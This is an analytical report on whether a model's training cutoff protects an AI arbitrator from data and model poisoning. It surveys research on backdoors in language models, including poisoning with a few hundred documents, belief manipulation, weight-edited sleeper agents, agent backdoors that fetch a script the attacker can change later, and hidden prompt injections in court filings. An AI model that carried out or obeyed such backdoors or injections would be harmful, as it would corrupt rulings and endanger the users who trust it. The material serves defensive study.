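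Such an edit doesn't violate the cutoff either, since it comes before the snapshot. An attacker who times a Wikipedia edit needs to learn of the use only hours before the last snapshot the developer collects, whereas Andrew Hall argued that a poisoner has to act far in advance. The buyer therefore can't count on the time it takes to run a campaign as extra protection.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but their paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

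### Post-training and silent updates

Post-training can add text from after the published cutoff, such as example answers that a contractor wrote for Alder and Bexley's model in April 2025. This doesn't hurt the two companies much, because the developer froze the weights in June 2025 and they signed their contract in February 2026. Counting from the freeze instead of the published cutoff reduces their margin from thirteen months to eight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also treats the release date as a strict upper limit on a model's knowledge. The exception is the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, which can include later information.

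*LLMLagBench* treats the release date as a hard limit for models whose weights anyone can download, but calls it less reliable for models that run only on the developer's servers. A customer who sends questions to a server can't see which weights produce the answers. Most developers keep the weights of a released version fixed, according to the *Pitfalls* paper, so an unannounced update would be unusual.

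A vague contract is probably a bigger danger. If Alder and Bexley had agreed to use "the developer's current model", a new release in October 2026 could replace their judge with a model trained on data from after they signed, without the developer breaking any promise.

### Fine-tuning for the dispute

Fine-tuning is extra training on a fairly small set of examples to prepare a model for a particular job. Suppose that in October 2026 Alder and Bexley pay a consultant to fine-tune their model on a thousand past rulings about cold storage, so that it learns the relevant law. By then many people would know who the parties are, what they disagree about and which model will decide, so the January 2025 cutoff would no longer stop an attacker from knowing what to target. Bexley could bribe the consultant or supply a few invented rulings in which the warehouse wins.

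A little fine-tuning can also change a model a lot. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small number of hostile examples undid the safety training of production-scale models, and another in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened it. Those experiments concern refusals of dangerous requests, so they don't show how easily a few false rulings would bias a judge, but they do make it unwise to assume that a fine-tuned model still behaves like the original.

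Developers often store the results of fine-tuning in an adapter, a small file of additional weights used alongside the frozen main weights. The main weights still match their hash from 2025, so the model can look untouched even if the adapter has changed how the model rules.

### Tampering with the files

An attacker may also tamper with datasets and models that other people download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can cause coding agents to run malicious code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes the same risk for fine-tuned models shared on public sites such as Hugging Face. If the consultant starts from one of these, his model may contain a backdoor planted by someone neither company has heard of.

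Someone who can alter the weights directly doesn't need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announces a way to backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and reprogrammed them to recognise a trigger and output an attacker's command. In one example, a change of date could set off the backdoor. The agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety tests. The attacker must be able to modify the stored weights, perhaps through a compromised account, and Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

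Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but it is just as effective against a buyer who relies on dates. Alder and Bexley could download a 2025 model that somebody altered in October 2026, and everything the developer had published about its training cutoff would still be true of the original.

Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents can spot such edits, but Pogorelec reports that detecting them reliably requires comparing the weights with the originals. The companies should therefore check their copy against a hash the developer published at release. Even if the hashes match, the original may already have been poisoned. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that hashes, signatures and other records of origin improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

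### Documents that the model looks up

A model can also read documents while it works, for example through a web search. These enter its context window, the text it can draw on for the current task, without changing its weights. A training cutoff doesn't apply to them. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes attacks shifting over time from pretraining data to weights, and then to the outside applications and tools that feed text to a finished model.

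Suppose the judge searches the web in November 2026 to find out how long the power cut lasted. Bexley knows the question will matter and can edit a page about the outage the night before. It doesn't have to worry about crawlers, filters or which model the parties will pick. The false page may not convince the model, but Bexley can test it on the same model beforehand.

Alder and Bexley could avoid this by turning off web search and giving the model only the contract and their written arguments. A judge for prediction markets usually needs outside sources, because it has to rule on events that happened after its training. The trade-off is that an older model's training data covers less of the recent past, so the model must rely more on sources that an informed attacker can still change.

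The companies can save every page that the model looks up, so if Alder later discovers that Bexley edited one of them, it can ask for a new ruling without that page. Nobody could do the same for a poisoned page in the pretraining data, because retraining the model without it would be too expensive.

### What the parties have to fix

Banerjee, writing for the AI policy institute IAPS, defines the integrity of an AI system as a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs it. A cutoff date covers only part of this. To rule out influence from after a given date, Alder and Bexley would have to fix five things and keep evidence for each.

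| What to fix | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records of when the developer collected each dataset, including those for post-training | Outsiders can rarely check the records |
| Weights | A hash that the developer published at release | A hosted service might run different weights |
| Adapters | Proof that there are none, or a hash from before the contract | The fine-tuning examples may have come from an interested party |
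| Prompt | The full wording, in the contract | A hosted service might add instructions of its own |
| Sources | A closed list of documents, with saved copies | The parties wrote some of the documents themselves |

The hash of the weights is the most valuable evidence. If it was public in June 2025 and still matches, then all the text that shaped those weights dates from June 2025 or earlier, regardless of the developer's stated cutoff. The companies can establish this without seeing any training data. Records of the data could only establish an earlier date, and most developers don't publish enough for anyone to check.

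The research institute Ai2 is an exception because it publishes the training data for its Olmo models. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, who worked on *Dated Data*, explains that his team also applied its method to some closed models but couldn't verify those results as it could for Olmo.

The hash works as proof only if the companies, or somebody they both trust, can download and run the weights. If they use a hosted model, they can specify its exact version in the contract, but they have only the developer's word that the weights behind that name in November 2026 are the ones it froze in June 2025.

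## How much poisoned data does an attack need, and does it survive later training?

A matching hash can't rule out poison that entered the training data of Alder and Bexley's model before June 2025. How much this should worry the two companies depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether the poison's effect survives post-training. Researchers have studied both questions by training models from scratch on data they poisoned themselves.

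### Four attacks with 0.1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pretraining data and follow the effects through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open dataset. For the poisoned models, about 100 million of those tokens (0.1%) were poison, scattered at random through the data. The team then post-trained every model on clean data, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

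The simplest attack, called denial of service, worked best. It was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Even after post-training, up to 100% of the answers to such prompts were gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones.

The backdoor for repeating private prompts also survived. In the larger models, it leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. The jailbreak, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. The models couldn't reliably give coherent harmful answers even before post-training, so post-training didn't cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models need more poisoned data to learn such a complicated behaviour.

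The remaining attack, belief manipulation, also survived, but the team counted any measurable effect after post-training, however small, as survival. The denial-of-service attack stayed close to full strength, so they cut the amount of poison tenfold at a time to find where it would stop working. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the data as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%, which is one million tokens.

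If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they would have to write more text as datasets grew. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is realistic because Wikipedia edits alone might poison 0.27% of the data used to train OLMo, the open model whose design they used. But all of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 collection.

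### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, the team also tried half and twice that ratio. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

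The researchers reused the gibberish attack, with poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

Together, the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor about as well.

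Souly and colleagues' explanation is that larger models train on more clean data but also learn from fewer examples. The trigger's rarity probably also helps the attacker. If a phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, another billion pages of clean text give the model no evidence about what normally follows it.

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset would be easier to poison, because it draws on more places where an attacker can leave text. Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take almost six million documents of this length. If 250 were still enough, the attacker would need to control only about one token in 24 million. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so this is an extrapolation from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

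The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another test, they poisoned copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches of poisoned data, so the amount of clean text they had already trained on made little difference.

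Fine-tuning gave similar results. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team fitted a formula to the attack success rate *s*, where *n* is the number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones:

*s* = 0.86 / *n*ᵏ, with *k* = 0.86ᵇ

Every extra poisoned example makes *k* smaller, and as *k* approaches zero, *n* stops mattering. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their results, so this exact one shouldn't be taken too seriously.

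In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also found a fine-tuning threshold of around 50 poisoned examples. It hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Exceptions to the fixed count

The figure of 250 documents comes from training a model to do something very simple, which is to produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoning could make a software agent run an attacker's command. There, 250 documents had no effect at any size tested, and 2,500 worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Ruling for whichever party uses a certain phrase is arguably closer to running a command than to producing gibberish, because the model still has to write a sensible judgment.

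Percentages do matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ *C ε*ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If they stay the same, then halving the poisoned share divides the damage by 2ᵃ. Dilution therefore protects a model's general quality, even though it didn't protect Souly and colleagues' models against a backdoor. This suits a poisoner with a narrow aim, because a few hundred documents are unlikely to lower the model's scores on standard tests and alert the developer.

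More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers in prompts that all contained the same first name. They kept only lists of numbers, which contained no German, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. It never answered in German. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 clean lists mixed in. The original model had written these without the German instruction, for prompts that didn't contain the name. After this fine-tuning, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the others.

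The likely reason is that, in the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show it the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)).

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

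The formula also implies that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With only 50, *L* can't rise above about 3%, no matter how much clean data there is. In the experiment, the backdoor began to work at about 500.

Suppose the consultant who fine-tunes Alder and Bexley's model doubts a batch of rulings, so he trains a test model on that batch alone, sees nothing wrong, and approves it. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the batch could still plant a backdoor once he mixes it with genuine rulings. They used small models and didn't test pretraining, so it isn't clear whether ordinary web text would help a poisoner in the same way.

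### Changing a preference without a trigger

Belief manipulation is especially worrying for an AI judge because it doesn't require a trigger in the case. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of competing factual claims. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, used 40 in the poisoned data with answers that always favoured the same side, and kept 10 for testing. In the factual pairs, they always favoured the false claim, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest.

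The attack counted as successful on a test question if the model gave a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer. After post-training, poisoned models consistently preferred the attacker's side more often than clean models did, by at most 25 percentage points, for both products and facts. A shift of that size wouldn't decide every case, but it could matter a great deal in a close one.

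Graf and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with smaller models and three pairs of rival companies. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with biased answers and used 40 as poison and 20 for testing. They then post-trained the models on clean example answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the attacker's company than clean models of the same size did.

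| Parameters | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before post-training, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

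When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, pretraining shifted models of every size by around 20 points. Post-training then removed most of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Poison without labels marking questions and answers is harder to filter out, but its effect on the largest model disappeared.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which the bias outlasted two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Differences in the poisoned data may explain part of the discrepancy. Graf and colleagues gave each model only 40 different texts about one pair of companies, repeated many times, while Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 questions about a hundred pairs. Repeating a few texts many times may teach a model certain sentences without giving it a preference that carries over into conversation.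 Neither team tested this explanation.

Graf and colleagues' figures also allow a rough check on whether belief manipulation depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their percentage of the training data. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the data is about 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-parameter model, and 0.001% is about 280,000 for the 709-million-parameter model. The shifts before post-training were 9.5 and 11.1 points, which are close given the tenfold difference in percentage. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Two comparisons between models of different sizes aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a larger dataset may offer little protection here either.

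Developers could also struggle to tell how close a model is to switching from a true answer to a false one. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that when models received further pretraining on false statements, their preference for the true answer often stayed steady for a long time and then flipped suddenly. When all the new text was poisoned, a shift was visible after roughly 100,000 tokens. A developer who finds that a small amount of poisoned text has no effect therefore can't assume that a slightly larger amount is safe.

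### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training, which they name as an important gap. They did, however, continue pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had spread the poison through the data, but they had too few runs to say why.

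They also poisoned Pythia with five batches near the end of its pretraining, then finished the run on clean data. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore lowers it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so removing the last traces can take a very long time. Clean fine-tuning worked better in a separate experiment, where 100,000 examples reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted earlier in fine-tuning to nearly zero.

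In its most encouraging test, the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Training on 2,000 such examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples reduced it to below 30% in a version of GPT-3.5 that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning.

This training directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted, as safety training does when the attacker wants harmful answers. The developer of Alder and Bexley's model had no reason to include exercises on whether a power cut excuses a warehouse, so post-training might never have touched that subject, even if somebody had poisoned the model on it.

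Results differ on how much post-training weakens other backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean preference data disabled a backdoor planted through poisoned example answers, but Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived the same kind of training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that training on clean example answers greatly weakened backdoors in software agents, but that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, could preserve what was left and sometimes strengthened it.

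The evidence on model size conflicts too. Post-training removed more of the bias from Graf and colleagues' larger models, while the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived better in larger ones. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for most of their attacks. None of these trends is a safe basis for predicting what happens in a commercial model, which may be far larger than any model in these studies.

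The test models were also weaker than real products. Zhang and colleagues' training runs were 5% as long as OLMo's full pretraining, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Jailbreak results from models that can barely hold a conversation are a poor guide to whether the attack would work on more capable ones.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text, which may also weaken poison before training begins. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned text, it removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the claims used for belief manipulation. Gibberish attacks do best in laboratory tests, but they may therefore be among the easiest to stop in practice.

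### What the attacker has to choose in advance

The attackers in these experiments needed to know very little about the model. Zhang and colleagues' attacker didn't know the model's design or conversation format, so they wrote the poison in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the finished model's. An attacker could therefore write poison for a model that its developer hasn't designed yet, so an early cutoff doesn't deprive them of any technical information they need.

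The attacker must still choose a trigger and a behaviour for a backdoor, or a topic and a side for belief manipulation, before the training data closes. Both belief experiments used new test questions, but these were about the same products, companies or facts as the poison. Neither experiment showed that praise for a printer brand makes a model favour the brand's owner in a lawsuit, or that it affects a ruling about an unrelated product such as frozen prawns.

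An attacker who wanted to help Bexley in 2024 would have had to write about Bexley itself, or about a rule that might one day matter to it. Bexley's obscurity might even help the attacker. Few pages mention a small cold store, compared with the millions that discuss Boeing and Airbus, so a few hundred false pages could make up most of what a model learns about it. The experiments didn't cover companies that obscure.

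An attacker can make many guesses because each one needs little poisoned data. Each of Zhang and colleagues' belief-manipulation models learned from poisoned data covering a hundred separate comparisons, and Clarke and colleagues taught one model five backdoors at once. If 250 documents were enough to plant a rule of contract law, 25,000 would cover a hundred rules, and the attacker would need only one of them to come up in a dispute.

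Getting the documents into the training data, however, is harder than writing them. Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion rate of 0.13%, so an attacker would need to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the data. They consider this feasible with automated commenting. In the earlier invented example, an attacker expected to gain $10,000 from a single dispute, so he would lose money if each comment cost more than about five cents. If the same poison could help him in 200 disputes, he could afford about $10 per comment.

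An attacker might need more than 250 poisoned comments like those Graf and colleagues used, because these averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. No one has measured how many documents it takes to make a model misread a contract.

Being able to poison a model with few resources also doesn't help the attacker predict which disputes will arise. To profit from Alder and Bexley's dispute, he would have needed to plant a rule broad enough to cover it or a backdoor useful in almost any case.

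## Can a backdoor planted with no particular use in mind be exploited later?

A backdoor that would be useful in almost any case lets an attacker put off most of his decisions. He has to choose the trigger and what it makes the model do while he can still add to the training data. He can decide later who the victim will be, when the trigger will reach the model and, with some backdoors, what harm will follow. If someone had planted the invoice backdoor in 2023, a supplier who bought the trigger phrase in 2026 could use it to cheat a company founded that year. An early cutoff prevents an attacker from tailoring the poisoned data to what he learns later, so it gives little protection against a backdoor that doesn't need such tailoring.

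### Planting first and choosing the target later

Attacks of this kind predate chatbots. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in image-recognition models that other people would later adapt. In their example, an attacker ties a trigger to the facial features of someone a celebrity-recognition model can't yet identify, then releases the model. The backdoor does nothing until a customer trains the model to recognise that person. After that, the model identifies anyone who displays the trigger as that person. Yao and colleagues point out that attackers could plant such backdoors speculatively, months or even years before the target is worth attacking.

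But their attacker has to choose the person in advance and collect photographs. He also trains the original model himself and relies on customers leaving many of its layers unchanged, because training more of the layers disrupted the backdoor. A stranger who posts text on the web doesn't control how the original model is trained or how many of its layers are later retrained.

An attacker can backdoor a text model without knowing what it will be used for. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) did this with a trigger that makes the model's predictions go wrong. *UOR* (2023) notes that this disrupts a later task without steering it towards an answer of the attacker's choice. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) instead tied the trigger to a fixed pattern in the model's internal numbers. The answer this pattern produces depends on the later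 task, so it might be "not spam" in a spam filter and "positive" in a program that sorts reviews. *UOR* describes attacks that plant several triggers with different patterns, which together can cover all the possible answers. The attacker could then try each trigger on the finished product to find which one gives the answer he wants.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an early general-purpose backdoor for chatbots, in which a trigger makes the model comply with any harmful request.

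### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Most of these attackers controlled the model or its later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tested an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data. University and Anthropic researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of the open Qwen3 models. Each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The researchers then turned the models into agents that answer requests with terminal commands. This post-training used only clean data, in three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

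The attacker knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data, the conversation format, the system prompt or the agent's tools. He wanted the agent to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from his web address.

The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing the name of a particular AI company. That company's computers would already have such paths, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training.

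The table gives attack success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs. The team's headline figures count a request as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An appendix gives the single-attempt rate.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Planted trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Planted trigger, single attempt |
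|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Measuring success by the best of 32 attempts makes sense if the attacker would accept any victim, because an agent with many users may encounter the trigger thousands of times and the attack needs to work only once. If two companies ask a model for one ruling, the single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure. That rate was less than 2% for the planted trigger in the largest model.

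Repeating a request also helps less than one might expect. In one run of the largest model, the planted trigger worked in 3.96% of single attempts. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success for

1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

of requests. The actual figure was 20%. The backdoor therefore worked about one time in five on a fifth of the requests, and never in 32 attempts on the rest.

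Without a trigger, the backdoor had almost no visible effect. On a standard set of terminal requests, the post-trained agents produced the attacker's command 0.0% of the time. On the planted-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests, averaging 58.5% at the largest size while clean models averaged 58.3%, so a buyer comparing scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

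Poison written as ordinary technical prose, which stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, worked much better than imitation conversations that acted it out. The natural trigger's rate was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations, and the planted trigger's rate was 10.5% with prose and zero with conversations. The team suggests that a model trained on the prose learns the link as a fact it can apply in any format, while the conversations teach a pattern of response that clean post-training easily overwrites.

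### How far the result stretches

The success rate rose with model size for both triggers. The researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. The trend is a good reason for developers to run the test themselves, but it doesn't show that any commercial model contains such a backdoor.

Less poison weakened the attack sharply. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the planted trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts, and on 0.07%, about one in 1,400, in a single attempt. These results came from one run of the largest model. Another run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse over 32 attempts, at 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. The natural trigger looks far more dangerous at 0.1% of the data, roughly 500,000 documents, but the only smaller dose the team reports for the largest model is 250 documents,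 which had no effect. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to comment on about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data, and would probably need another route, such as running large websites.

With the same dose of poison, the natural trigger's success rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model also varied by chance, from 24.4% in one run to 83.5% in another. An attacker can't tell in advance how well the trigger will work, but he can find out once the model is on sale, and so can anyone thinking of buying the trigger from him.

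Clean preference training barely affected this backdoor. With the natural trigger, the largest model's rate fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. Preference data from the same public collection disabled a different backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, probably because that backdoor produced harmful answers, which the data is meant to discourage. A generic backdoor may therefore last longer if it produces behavior that developers don't think to train against.

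The assumption that post-training is clean may also be wrong. Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes how an attacker could tamper with those agents' environment during recording. The poisoned recordings can then end up in the training data even though the attacker never accesses the developer's own systems.

### Natural triggers and planted ones

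Some of the ninefold gap in the table between the natural trigger and the planted one probably comes from the tasks rather than the triggers themselves, because the team tested them on different kinds of request. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The planted trigger appeared in notes attached to everyday tasks with files and logs, and the team had removed any task that involved downloading or installing something.

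The natural trigger worked on file paths that the model had never seen. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. The model had evidently learned to react to the company's name, not just to memorised paths. But the trigger-free tests didn't include software set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it isn't clear how strictly the backdoor was limited to that company.

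By choosing that name, the attacker guessed who the victim would be, but he didn't need to know whether the company's AI agents would fix bugs, move files or pay suppliers. He only had to expect that the company would one day run agents on its own computers, which anyone could have predicted years ago. An early cutoff would protect a company that chose its name after the cutoff, but not an established one.

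A person's voice can also serve as a natural trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models to misbehave whenever they heard a certain person speak. Using two minutes of real recordings of the actress Judi Dench and additional cloned speech, they created a backdoor that worked on 90.2% of new clips of her voice in one model and 97.0% in another. It went off on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' clips, respectively. Another version inserted an instruction into the transcript to transfer $5,000, and AI agents that received the transcripts made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. This attacker poisoned the fine-tuning, and clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger could do the same through pretraining. But it does show that the attacker needs to do little once the model is in use,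 because the victim sets off the backdoor by speaking.

With a planted trigger, the attacker can choose his victim after the model is trained, but he then has to get the trigger into the model's input. A natural trigger appears there without his help, but he has to choose it before the training cutoff. He could try to avoid committing to a victim that early by choosing a very common phrase, such as "force majeure". The backdoor would then activate on thousands of unrelated contracts, and someone would eventually notice.

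### Changing the effect after the weights are frozen

The poisoned agent learns a fixed link between a trigger and a command, not what the attacker's script does. The command fetches whatever script is at the attacker's web address when it runs, so the attacker can rewrite the script as often as he likes without changing the model.

Suppose an attacker plants a link to a script he controls in 2023, and the link ends up in the training data of a model with a January 2025 cutoff. The script could be harmless for years. In October 2026 he learns that a shipping company has given an agent based on this model access to its customer records, so he replaces the script with one that copies them. The malicious script was then written after the training cutoff, the freeze and the company's decision to use the model.

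The timing argument doesn't cover this case, even though its premises are still true. Nobody knew about the shipping company's plans before the cutoff, and no later text changed the weights. Nobody aimed the poison at this use either. The attacker aimed the script instead, and it never had to pass through the training data. Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor worked similarly, because he didn't have to decide in advance what he would do once his password let him in.

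To keep this flexibility, the attacker has to control the same web address for years, and if he lets it expire, whoever buys it next could inherit the backdoor. Because the backdoor relies on one fixed command, a defender who discovers the address can block it for every agent at once. An agent with no internet connection can't fetch the script. The experiment also didn't show that poisoning can plant anything more sophisticated than a fixed command. The researchers leave open whether it could plant commands that adapt to the victim's system or make a model insert subtle flaws into code.

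A model that only writes text can't fetch a script, but an attacker could in theory still change a backdoor's effect after planting it. If the trigger made the model obey whatever instruction came next, the attacker could write that instruction when he used the backdoor. The closest attempt to plant this through pretraining is the jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested. It failed, but their models were too weak for the result to be conclusive.

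### Getting a trigger into the evidence

Alder and Bexley's model has no tools, so the download backdoor is useless against it. At worst, the ruling would contain a strange line of code. Bexley would need a backdoor that affects what the model writes and a way to get the trigger into something the model reads.

The second part looks easy, because each company writes its own argument. Real arbitration already works like this. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the parties submit briefs, the AI summarises them, and the parties comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award, which a human reviews.

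But the other side also reads the brief, and a string of odd characters would stand out. People have tried to get around this by hiding text. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a plaintiff in Connecticut put instructions to AI systems in tiny white letters throughout a court filing. A court employee noticed the extra white space, and the judge sanctioned the plaintiff, even though the court doesn't use AI to process documents. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes a case in which the court's own AI flagged the hidden text, and the lawyers had to pay a $16,000 fine.

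Those attempts were prompt injection and needed no poisoned model. A backdoor trigger would be harder to recognise, because it doesn't have to be an instruction. A hidden instruction to rule for the plaintiff is obviously improper, but a meaningless string might pass for a formatting error. The trigger might not even need to be hidden. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence structure and a style of writing. Alder's lawyers could read an entire brief in an unusual style without suspecting that the style was a trigger.

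### Gibberish is easier to plant than a verdict

The 250-document backdoor only made models write gibberish, which is of no use to a party that wants a favourable ruling. Anthropic, which took part in that study, describes such behaviours as low-stakes.

A backdoor that makes the model produce nonsense could still help a party that would rather have no ruling. Alder wants €3 million, and Bexley keeps the money while the case is undecided. If the model produces nonsense whenever its input includes Bexley's brief, and the contract doesn't cover that, Bexley gains time and perhaps a better settlement. But the trick is easy to notice, because Alder could run the model on each document separately, find that only Bexley's brief causes the problem, and ask why.

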